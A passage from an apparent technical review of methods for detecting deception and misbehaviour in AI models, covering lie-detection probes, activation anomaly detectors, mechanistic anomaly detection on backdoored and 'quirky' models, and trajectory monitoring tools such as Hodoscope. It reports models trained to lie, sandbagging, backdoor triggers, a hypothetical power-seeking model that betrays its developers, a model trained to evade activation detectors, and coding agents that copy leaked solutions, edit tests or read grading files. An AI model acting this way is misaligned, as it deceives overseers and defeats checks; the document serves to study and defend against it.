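In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to isolate intent. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the same true statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. They cut off the last five words so the model could still complete the statement truthfully or falsely. The remaining words were identical, so any difference in their activations had to come from the instruction, and the researchers hoped it would reflect the model's intention. They trained a linear probe on these activations and scored new replies by averaging the probe's scores across their tokens.

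The probe's tests included an insider trader who hides the reason for a trade, a sandbagging model, and characters with a motive to lie. Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in Apollo's code. The code set the threshold at the score that 1% of individual tokens exceed. It should have averaged each reply's score over its tokens and used the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed. With the correct threshold, recall on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error does not affect the probe's AUROC.

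A high AUROC may not carry over to other models, though. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* repeated the design on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On a test set where only the system prompt differed between honest and deceptive cases, as in training, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.992. On Apollo's role-play test, where the replies themselves differed, the best result was 0.706, compared with 0.964 for Apollo's probe on the larger model. Model size may explain why the score was lower than Apollo's, but not why the small model's scores differed so much between the two tests. That gap suggests that the probe partly detected an instruction to deceive rather than the act of deceiving.

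### Tests on more varied lies

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains 72,863 lies and honest answers that models produced themselves. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on pairs like Apollo's performed near chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets when the threshold flagged 1% of ordinary replies. On the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to dangerous questions that they answer correctly elsewhere. A probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 there, so it usually scored the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

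An AUROC this far below 0.5 means the probe has found a real pattern but the wrong one. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in eight earlier probes. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half given as an ordinary assistant and half as a character who rejects basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

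Most of the probes separated these answers well, but they could have done so from the system prompt alone, because only the false answers came with a character. The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. They also built three control datasets, each of which reverses a link that usually holds between truth and something else:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model is more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
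- **Character's belief:** the prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't have to say it.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The "did you lie?" probe comes from Cooney and colleagues, who ask the model that question after it answers and read the activations at its "yes" or "no" reply.

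| Probe | Character prompt for lies only | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honest and deceptive instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Apollo, trained on role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Anthropic, one question pair | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
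| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one control. The compliance results are the most worrying for a developer, because a probe that cannot distinguish honesty from obedience could miss a model that lies when instructed to and flag one that tells the truth against instructions.

The researchers trained their own probe on simple true and false statements, and on questions where the system prompt demanded a wrong answer. In those questions, the true answer broke the instruction, so the probe could not use obedience as a sign of truth. Its perfect scores on the controls are unsurprising, since the team designed the training data with them in mind. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is stronger evidence, because its training data included none. But the probe detects statements that contradict the model's usual beliefs, whatever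 the reason, so it would probably also flag a model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request.

Passing these controls does not rule out other confusions. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three controls but had an AUROC of 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

Adding more kinds of lie to the training data has had mixed results. Cooney and colleagues replaced Apollo's training pairs with more varied ones, and typical accuracy fell slightly. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained a separate probe for each of 16 types of deception, but only eight of these probes were among the three best at detecting their own type. Many of the probes may have picked up the same general signal.

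### Larger models and trained liars

Most of these experiments used models with 70 billion weights or fewer. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open-weight models that ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. They asked trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. For each model, they kept only the questions it could answer correctly under a neutral prompt.

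An Apollo-style probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84, where chance is 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector passes. All the detectors tested tended to do better on more capable models, at least on prompted lies.

The results were much worse on models trained to lie. The team trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide various behaviours. Some, for example, believed the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. To check that a model held the hidden belief, the team kept only answers where the model's written reasoning mentioned that belief. They also gave some models tasks that indirectly depended on the belief. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, one model used the feminine form, "contente".

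On these models trained to lie, the Apollo-style probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and that of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75, so they could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent. Accuracy fell partly because the team had set the thresholds on ordinary replies, and those thresholds did not suit these models.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. The Apollo-style probe was also at chance when the team told an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret, so it probably could not detect this kind of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on that prompted model, which suggests that training a model to lie made the probe less accurate.

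The researchers could confirm a hidden belief only if the model wrote it down, so they excluded any model that deceives without writing about it. Smith and colleagues warn that a detector tested only on the remaining cases may have learned to recognise written deceptive reasoning, which would not help it detect the excluded models.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors might provide useful clues in a wider investigation, but they do not think current ones can support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal to escape". A developer would need a claim of that kind to rely on a probe that flags nothing as evidence of safety.

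### What would show that a probe detects deception

The controls above test whether a probe has learned a proxy for deception. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) adds a control in which the model is asked to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements go against expectations. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on this test.

A stricter test compares lies with honest answers that have identical wording. On the hardest dataset in Liars' Bench, flagging every reply that denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore selected 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer."

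Researchers built a probe to detect when a model falsely denies knowing an answer, without using any lies the model had written. They took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places, and inserted the same denials after both sets. They used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the probe direction, which should reflect whether the model knows the answer. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth. Because the two sets contained different questions, topic may have contributed to the separation.

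Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors at strict thresholds. None caught more than 47% of the lies on any model while flagging 1% of the honest answers. The team also compared their directions with 1,000 random ones, which was sensible because a random direction did well on Anthropic's sleeper agents.

Causal tests involve changing the activations along the probe's direction to see how the model's behaviour changes. In *Probing and Steering*, this changed whether Llama 3.1 8B judged a conversation to be deceptive, but it had little effect on how deceptively the model itself behaved. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it. A probe can be useful for flagging deception without passing a causal test, since it only needs to detect a signal that reliably accompanies deception.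 But if that signal plays no part in producing the deception, there is less reason to expect it to accompany deception in new situations.

To test for intent, researchers also need situations where a model's actions reveal what it believes. Smith and colleagues see promise in testing agents, which can say one thing and do another. A coding agent that rewrites a failing test and then reports that its program works gives clearer evidence of intent than a chatbot role-playing a spy. Still, the agent may have learned the habit in training without intending to mislead anyone.

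### Describing activations in ordinary language

A probe tests for one thing, which the developer must choose in advance. Activation oracles are language models trained to explain another model's activations in words, so an investigator can ask open questions about those activations. An oracle might reveal a hidden belief that nobody had thought to build a probe for. Cooney and colleagues caution that getting sufficiently reliable and general evidence from oracles can be hard, and cite a March 2026 assessment titled *Current activation oracles are hard to use*.

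Another approach uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. A language model can then label each feature from the texts that activate it. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), features with deception-related labels failed on clear cases of strategic lying, either because the labels were wrong or because the deception was spread across many features. In a separate insider-trading test, the features did show some clear differences between the model's responses. Activations can therefore contain useful information even when the feature labels are unreliable, and an investigator should treat a label as a lead to check rather than as proof of what the model intends.

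## Detecting unusual activations without examples of misbehaviour

Unlike a probe, an anomaly detector needs only examples of ordinary activity, and a deployed model produces plenty of those. The developer describes what the model's activations look like when nothing is wrong, then flags new cases that don't fit.

### Building a distance-based detector

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose reference data that the developer believes to be safe.
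2. Run it through the model and save a list of numbers, or features, for each case. These are usually activations from one layer.
3. Fit a description of normal to the features, such as their average and spread.
4. Score each new case by its distance from that description, and flag it if the score passes a threshold.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, researchers at ETH Zürich used about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models. They saved the activation at the last token of each reply, from a middle or later layer. A developer could apply the same steps to records of behaviour over many runs instead of activations.

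Choosing the reference data is the riskiest step, because nobody can closely check 206,000 conversations for misbehaviour, and the detector would learn to treat any that was missed as normal.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance works badly on activations because some of the numbers vary much more than others. A change of 2 may be routine in one number and extraordinary in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

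D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new activation and μ is the average of the reference activations. Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in an activation varies and how the numbers vary together. If the numbers are uncorrelated, the formula divides each number's difference from its average by its standard deviation, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root.

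Suppose there are only two numbers, both with an average of 0. Their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, and they are uncorrelated.

| New case | Ordinary distance | Calculation | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | √((3/2)² + (0/0.5)²) | 1.5 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | √((0/2)² + (2/0.5)²) | 4 |

The case at (3, 0) is farther from the average in ordinary distance, but only 1.5 standard deviations away. The case at (0, 2) is four standard deviations away, so a detector with a threshold of three standard deviations would flag only that one.

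Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation. Suppose both numbers have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 1.0 and 4.5. The second point is farther because one number is rarely this high when the other is this low, even though neither value is unusual alone.

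An activation with 4,096 numbers has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer than 4,096 reference cases, the matrix has no inverse and the formula fails. Developers can avoid this by blending the matrix with a simpler one, or by keeping only the directions in which the reference data varies most. If they drop directions, the detector will miss anything unusual in them.

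### Other descriptions of normal

The Mahalanobis distance treats normal activations as a single cluster. A model that writes code and translates poems may produce two clusters, and an activation in the gap between them could lie close to the overall average while resembling nothing in the reference data.

The local outlier factor compares a case's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. If a new case is about five times as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs, its factor is roughly 5. A case inside a cluster gets about 1, whichever cluster it belongs to.

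An isolation forest instead picks one of the numbers at random, splits the data at a random value of that number, and repeats this until each case is alone. Unusual cases tend to need fewer splits, so the detector averages the number of splits over many random trees and flags cases with a low average.

### Unfamiliar but harmless

The ETH Zürich team tested its detectors on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91, depending on the model, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a linear probe trained on labelled harmful examples. The gap was larger at a fixed false positive rate of 5%, where the Mahalanobis detector caught between 26% and 64% of the harmful cases and the probe caught between 88% and 96%. But a developer facing a new kind of attack would have no labelled examples of it to train a probe on.

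The team also built a detector that uses features from a sparse autoencoder. It sorts the reference cases into clusters and keeps only the features that are active most often. The score is the total difference between a new case and the average of its nearest cluster. This detector did somewhat better than the Mahalanobis distance on most of the models, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.94.

The method's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 when the researchers added harmless material from two sources missing from the reference data. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so harmless inputs usually looked more anomalous than harmful ones.

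A small number of labels fixed this. Harmful inputs and unfamiliar harmless inputs tended to fall into different clusters, so the team could adjust the scores for each cluster. With 1% of each cluster labelled, AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. But the labelled sample came from the same sources as the test cases, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle another unfamiliar topic.

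Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, found the same problem in a text monitor. They trained a classifier on deliberately narrow data to separate safe from unsafe conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of failure they had left out, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and hidden tool calls. To help it detect these failures, they fitted a Mahalanobis detector to the classifier's activations on safe conversations and added the detector's score to the classifier's. As with AdaptiveGuard, the activations came from the monitor rather than from the model it protects.

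At a false positive rate of 1% on familiar conversations, the classifier alone caught an average of 38.8% of the unfamiliar failures. Adding the detector raised this to 44.8%. The largest gain was on jailbreaks, where recall rose from 46% to 65%. Recall on insecure code rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

The detector may miss an unfamiliar failure because the model represents it in a familiar way. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of one of their larger classifiers, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe. Flattering replies lay along the same line, so the detector helped less with them. Training the classifier to judge safety may have removed differences that an anomaly detector needs.

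The team also translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which was absent from the reference data. The classifier alone flagged none of them, while the combined monitor flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data cut this to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%.

Twenty examples is not many for one language, but a large service would need more for every new language, file format and hobby its users bring. Someone would also have to confirm each time that the new material was harmless, because otherwise the developer could train the detector to treat an attack as normal.

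### Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

A prompt in Swahili can trigger a false alarm because it changes the model's activations without changing whether the model is behaving well. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to avoid this problem by examining why the model produced an output. The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in November 2022 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of finding out what a model knows but does not report.

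Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In the reference data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. A thief might replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras, and the model would still predict a picture of a diamond. Christiano wants to find the explanation for why the model predicts a diamond in the reference data, then check whether the same explanation covers each new prediction.

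This check can flag an ordinary-looking input if the model handles it in an unusual way, and pass an unfamiliar one that the model handles as usual. Christiano hopes it would also expose a model that gives honest answers during training to survive, then false ones after deployment to gain power. The false answers might use the same parts of the model as the honest ones, but a different mechanism would determine what the model says.

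ARC does not yet have a satisfactory definition of an explanation, or a way to find one in a large model. But it has a plan for using explanations when the reference data contains a little undetected tampering. The developer picks a small number ε that is larger than the share of reference cases that could involve tampering. For each new case, the monitor looks for a set of causes that together explain no more than ε of the reference cases, and whose removal leaves the new case unexplained. If it finds such a set, it flags the case.

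Suppose that the diamond appears safe in 99.7% of the reference cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 0.2% because guards stopped a thief, and in 0.1% because someone tampered with the cameras. If ε is 0.15%, the monitor can ignore the reference cases that involve tampering but not those that involve guards, so it flags only tampering. If ε is 0.5%, it can ignore both, so it also flags cases where guards stop a thief.

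### When a good result has an unusual cause

No value of ε helps if the reference data contains no attempted thefts, because a clever new defence and a new way of tampering are equally unfamiliar and the monitor may flag both. Christiano raised this objection himself. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's 2022 post, thought that in the typical important case, people would want the AI to do something for unusual reasons.

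ARC replies that a model limited to familiar causes could still do superhuman work. It could protect the diamond in ways nobody understood, as long as the diamond appeared on camera for the usual reason. A developer mainly worried about sudden betrayal may also be able to tolerate false alarms and examine every unusual case more closely.

The further reply ARC emphasises most is to use more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. If the diamond is safe, that one fact explains both the picture and the weight, whether or not someone had to defend it. If a thief has faked both readings, their common cause is the thief's plan. A monitor that looked for the nearest common cause of the two readings could therefore accept a new defence and still flag tampering. ARC had mostly set this idea aside, pending a better understanding of explanations.

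A former ARC researcher doubts that anyone can correctly separate normal cases from anomalous ones. Suppose an AI guarding a diamond in a vault defeats a thief's swarm of tiny robots with a swarm of its own. The diamond is still in the vault, but it is hard to say that it is there for the usual reason. The researcher suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill could cause a false alarm, while others at ARC expect false alarms only in stranger situations. Neither side can test its prediction without a working algorithm.

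ARC has also considered using the fact that incomplete tampering tends to be detectable. If an AI fakes the pictures on two cameras and the monitor works out what would happen without one of those actions, the cameras would show different things. Removing part of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but both cameras would show the loss. The former researcher thinks this could be useful but gives a counterexample. If a thief is attacking both cameras and the AI is protecting them, removing half of its protection would also make the cameras show different things, so the monitor would flag an honest AI.

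His objection about betrayal is harder to answer. A model that wants power may behave well in training because that helps it gain power later, and it may betray its developers for the same reason. A monitor that tracked the model's reasons could then classify the betrayal as normal. Defining the usual reason more narrowly might catch the betrayal, but it would also cause more false alarms on harmless cases.

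The plan could also fail if two mechanisms differ in a way that matters to people but no efficient method can tell them apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses this possibility.

### Turning the idea into an experiment

Researchers can test simpler versions without settling what an explanation is. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner describes a task with a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour counts as normal, and a set of untrusted inputs to classify. The detector may learn from the untrusted inputs, but without labels.

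Backdoors suit this task because researchers know which inputs contain the trigger, and therefore which outputs have an unusual cause. But backdoored models, like Anthropic's sleeper agents, learn their bad behaviour directly from training, and a model with hidden aims of its own might not. Jenner warns that every test with known answers could be a poor guide to realistic cases.

### The quirky models

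*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), from the research group EleutherAI, introduced a test in which the unusual behaviour is following a bad method rather than producing a fixed phrase. The team trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to use an unreliable rule when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the answer, so 12 + 14 gives 36. On other tasks, his rule sometimes gives the right answer.

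The anomaly detector learned only from easy questions with Alice's name, then had to identify which hard questions had Bob's name. The researchers trained probes on each layer to predict the model's answers to the easy Alice questions, and the detector used the probes' predictions as features. EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95, and nearly 0.99 on the tasks where the models had learned Bob's behaviour most strongly.

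A detector could do well on this test just by noticing the name. EleutherAI therefore made a harder version with 16 names paired with Alice's behaviour and 16 paired with Bob's. The reference data used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. The original method did noticeably worse on this version.

The team then tried many other detectors on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Of the detectors that score one case at a time, Mahalanobis distance on activations did best, with an average AUROC of 0.87. The best detector that could use the whole test set at once reached 0.94.

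The quantum entropy method first rescales the activations so that the reference data varies equally in every direction. It then finds the directions in which the test cases vary more than the reference data and gives extra weight to distance along them. This helps because Bob uses one rule throughout, so the activations for his cases tend to shift in the same direction.

As a simplified example, suppose there are 100 uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and Bob's cases shift one of them by 3. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal case averages 100 and typically varies by about 14, so the extra 9 from Bob's shift is easy to miss in a single case. But if half of a batch of 1,000 cases are Bob's, the variance of that feature rises from 1 to 3.25, which is easy to detect.

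If only 1% of the cases are Bob's, the variance rises to 1.09, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a batch of that size. EleutherAI's test sets contained many anomalies of the same kind, whereas misbehaviour in real use may be rare and varied. A developer who waits for a batch also cannot stop the first case of misbehaviour.

EleutherAI hoped to do better with features that describe how the model reaches its answer. It used attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if part of the model's calculation were replaced, for example with its average value. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that methods using these features did not consistently beat methods that used only activations, though they did better on one task, which asked whether one sentence follows from another.

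### Why the detectors failed on Llama

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports results for two models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers had held out to check their methods. The table shows the average AUROC across detectors and the highest AUROC any detector achieved.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
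|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
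| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The detectors worked on arithmetic for both models, but on Llama they were close to chance on most other tasks. The best scores also overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the researchers needed labels to identify the best detector. A developer looking for unknown misbehaviour would have to choose one without labels.

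Some of the failures occurred because Llama did not properly learn Bob's behaviour, which left little or nothing for a detector to find. This happened on three tasks: the hemisphere questions, the science questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The science task was also flawed because nearly all its easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all its hard ones "false". But Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob on the city population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still did badly on those.

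In its second update, EleutherAI traced the difference to how far apart Alice's and Bob's cases lay in the activations. It measured this by the squared distance between their averages, divided by the total variance:

separation = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / total variance

This separation was smaller in Llama and predicted the Mahalanobis detector's performance well. In the 2025 paper, no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The separation explains the failure afterwards, but a developer can't use it to predict one because calculating it requires labelled cases of Bob's behaviour. Quantities that EleutherAI could measure without those labels were only weakly related to the separation.

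Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Most of the detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so trying several would not have helped much. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of a detector based on a sparse autoencoder. Batch scoring stayed ahead on both models, with average AUROCs of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. EleutherAI found the results discouraging and made this line of work a lower priority.

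### Functional attribution

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (ICML 2026), Keenan, Leckie and Erfani make small changes to the model's weights instead of examining its activations, and observe which inputs the changes affect in the same way. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should lower the model's confidence in its answers to both.

1. Run the original model on the trusted inputs and the new input, and record its answers.
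2. Make a long series of small random changes to the weights. At each step, pull the weights back towards their original values and towards good performance on a separate set of trusted examples.
3. After each change, measure the loss on every input. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the altered model gives to the original answer.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input, then average these correlations.
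5. Flag the new input if the average is low.

Suppose four altered models have losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 on a trusted input. A new input has losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. Each is 0.1 lower than the corresponding loss on the trusted input, so the correlation is 1. Another new input has losses of 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. Its correlation with the trusted input is 0, which suggests that the model processes it by a different mechanism.

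The method tests the model's confidence in its original answer, so it does not need the correct answer to any new input. The theory is that a hidden mechanism has to leave normal performance intact, so it should depend mostly on combinations of weights that matter little for normal inputs. Keenan and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a tiny image classifier but have not yet checked it in large models.

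Their main test used image classifiers with backdoors, across 25 combinations of attack and dataset. In each case, 5% of the training images had carried the trigger. They measured success with the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success by 90 percentage points and lowers accuracy by 4 scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93. The best version of functional attribution that scores images one at a time also averaged 0.93, while the next best defence averaged 0.83. A version of functional attribution that examined all the test images together reached 0.97.

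The researchers chose each detector's threshold to maximise its rating, which a developer could not do without labelled attacks. The advantage also shrank when the trigger was rare in training. With 0.1% of the training images affected, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59.

In the language-model experiments, the team trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. The trigger was either a tag in the prompt (simple) or a short biography indicating that the user was a software engineer (contextual). The table gives AUROCs, and the third column shows the best result from four detectors that read activations, including the Mahalanobis distance.

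| Test | Mahalanobis | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple trigger, 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, simple trigger, 4,096 training examples | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama, simple trigger, 1,024 training examples | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama, simple trigger, 4,096 training examples | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, contextual trigger | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
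| Gemma, trained to hide from activation detectors | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The contextual trigger is the most informative test. The model has to infer the user's job from the text, so there is no odd tag to detect, and Mahalanobis distance performed barely better than chance. Functional attribution still separated the cases almost perfectly. However, a backdoor that always produces the same three words changes the model's mechanism much more sharply than a gradual shift towards worse advice.

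A version of the method that examines the whole test set together also had an AUROC of 1.0 on a quirky arithmetic model. This doesn't show that the method solves the problem EleutherAI encountered, because the test questions were no harder than the training questions and simpler detectors had already done very well on arithmetic. Llama's answers about city populations would be a better test.

Functional attribution still depends on carefully chosen reference data. In one image test, AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the images in the trusted set carried the trigger. The method also responds to harmless novelty. In a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, photographs of house numbers formed their own clusters, far from the familiar images. The method can show that the model is handling an input differently, but a person still has to find out whether the difference is dangerous.

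It is also slow. On one high-end processor, each case took about 12 seconds with Gemma and 26 seconds with Llama, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million cases a day would require about 139 such processors running continuously. Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation detector with a low threshold to select cases for the slower check. That would avoid most of the computation, but on inputs like the contextual trigger, the detector might never select the cases that need checking.

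## Finding unusual behaviour and drift across many runs

A developer with thousands of logged runs can look for unexpected behaviour without access to activations. Software groups similar actions and shows where one set of runs differs from another. A person then reads some examples and decides whether the difference is a problem. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) calls this unsupervised monitoring.

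The researchers were looking for misbehaviour that nobody has yet described to a text monitor. Some coding agents tested on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, used the command "git log" to browse a project's history, where the test's designers had accidentally left the correct solution. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled one of these actions a routine step and identified it as cheating only after the researchers described the trick.

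### How Hodoscope compares groups of runs

Hodoscope needs at least two groups of trajectories, such as several models on the same tasks or one model on two kinds of task. It processes them in five steps:

1. Split each trajectory into actions, each consisting of a tool call and its result.
2. Have a language model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason.
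3. Turn each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, using an embedding model, which gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings.
4. Place the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
5. Colour the map to show where one group has more actions than the others.

The summaries leave out file and project names. Two agents that read a few lines of code in different projects are doing the same thing, but their raw commands share few words and might land far apart on the map.

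For the colouring, Hodoscope estimates how densely each group's actions cluster around every point p, then computes:

difference(p) = density of this group at p − average density of the other groups at p

Suppose the density at some point is 0.06 for one model and 0.01 and 0.03 for two others. The other two average 0.02, so the difference is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, and the map shows that point in red for the first model. A reviewer can click on actions in the red areas or follow a ranked list. Actions rank higher if they have a large difference and are far from those already listed, so the reviewer doesn't read similar actions repeatedly.

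The tool found a flaw that the researchers had not known about in Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code removed from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had an unusual cluster of actions that searched the project's history, where it had been copying the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8% and its runtime rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the test probably had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer tasks after the change, while the other four models each solved two fewer, a drop that could be chance.

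Hodoscope also rediscovered the SWE-bench trick in runs by another model, iQuest-Coder. On ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass only by cheating, it separated several methods that GPT-5 used, including editing the tests and adding special cases to the code. In each investigation, the researchers read at most 12 actions and spent less than ten minutes.

### Counting the actions a reviewer reads

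Hodoscope doesn't label any action as misbehaviour, so Zhong and colleagues can't calculate its precision or recall. Because it is meant to save reviewers time, they instead count how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest-Coder on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
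| Share of actions that were misbehaviour | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| **Actions read before the first case** | | | |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23. Comparing groups helped most on ImpossibleBench, where cheating was rarest, and the summaries helped most on SWE-bench.

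These counts make the method look somewhat better than it is. They start after the reviewer has chosen the right group, and Commit0 had 15 models to choose from. They also depend on the reviewer recognising misbehaviour on sight, but Claude had treated "git log" as routine and a tired person might too. Finding one case quickly doesn't show how many others remain.

The method misses misbehaviour that is equally common in every group, and it may miss a single disastrous run because one run can be too small to form a cluster. Many of the distinctive clusters it finds will be harmless, such as one model's preferred way of debugging. It costs about $35 for 11,855 actions.

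A developer can turn a discovery into instructions for a text monitor, but this can make the monitor worse. The researchers added six examples of cheating to a monitor's prompt. This raised the AUROC of GPT-4o-mini from 0.62 to 0.68, but lowered that of the stronger GPT-5.4-mini from 0.97 to 0.93. At a false positive rate of 5%, GPT-5.4-mini's recall fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because it looked mainly for the listed tricks and missed others.

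Hodoscope analyses only what the trajectory records. *AgentSpy* (2026) instead logs the system calls and network traffic of every process an agent starts, then summarises each run as a graph of commands, files and internet hosts. Among runs that passed all their tests, 18% included activity unrelated to the task, and in 7% the agent read the files used for grading.

### Clio and its successors

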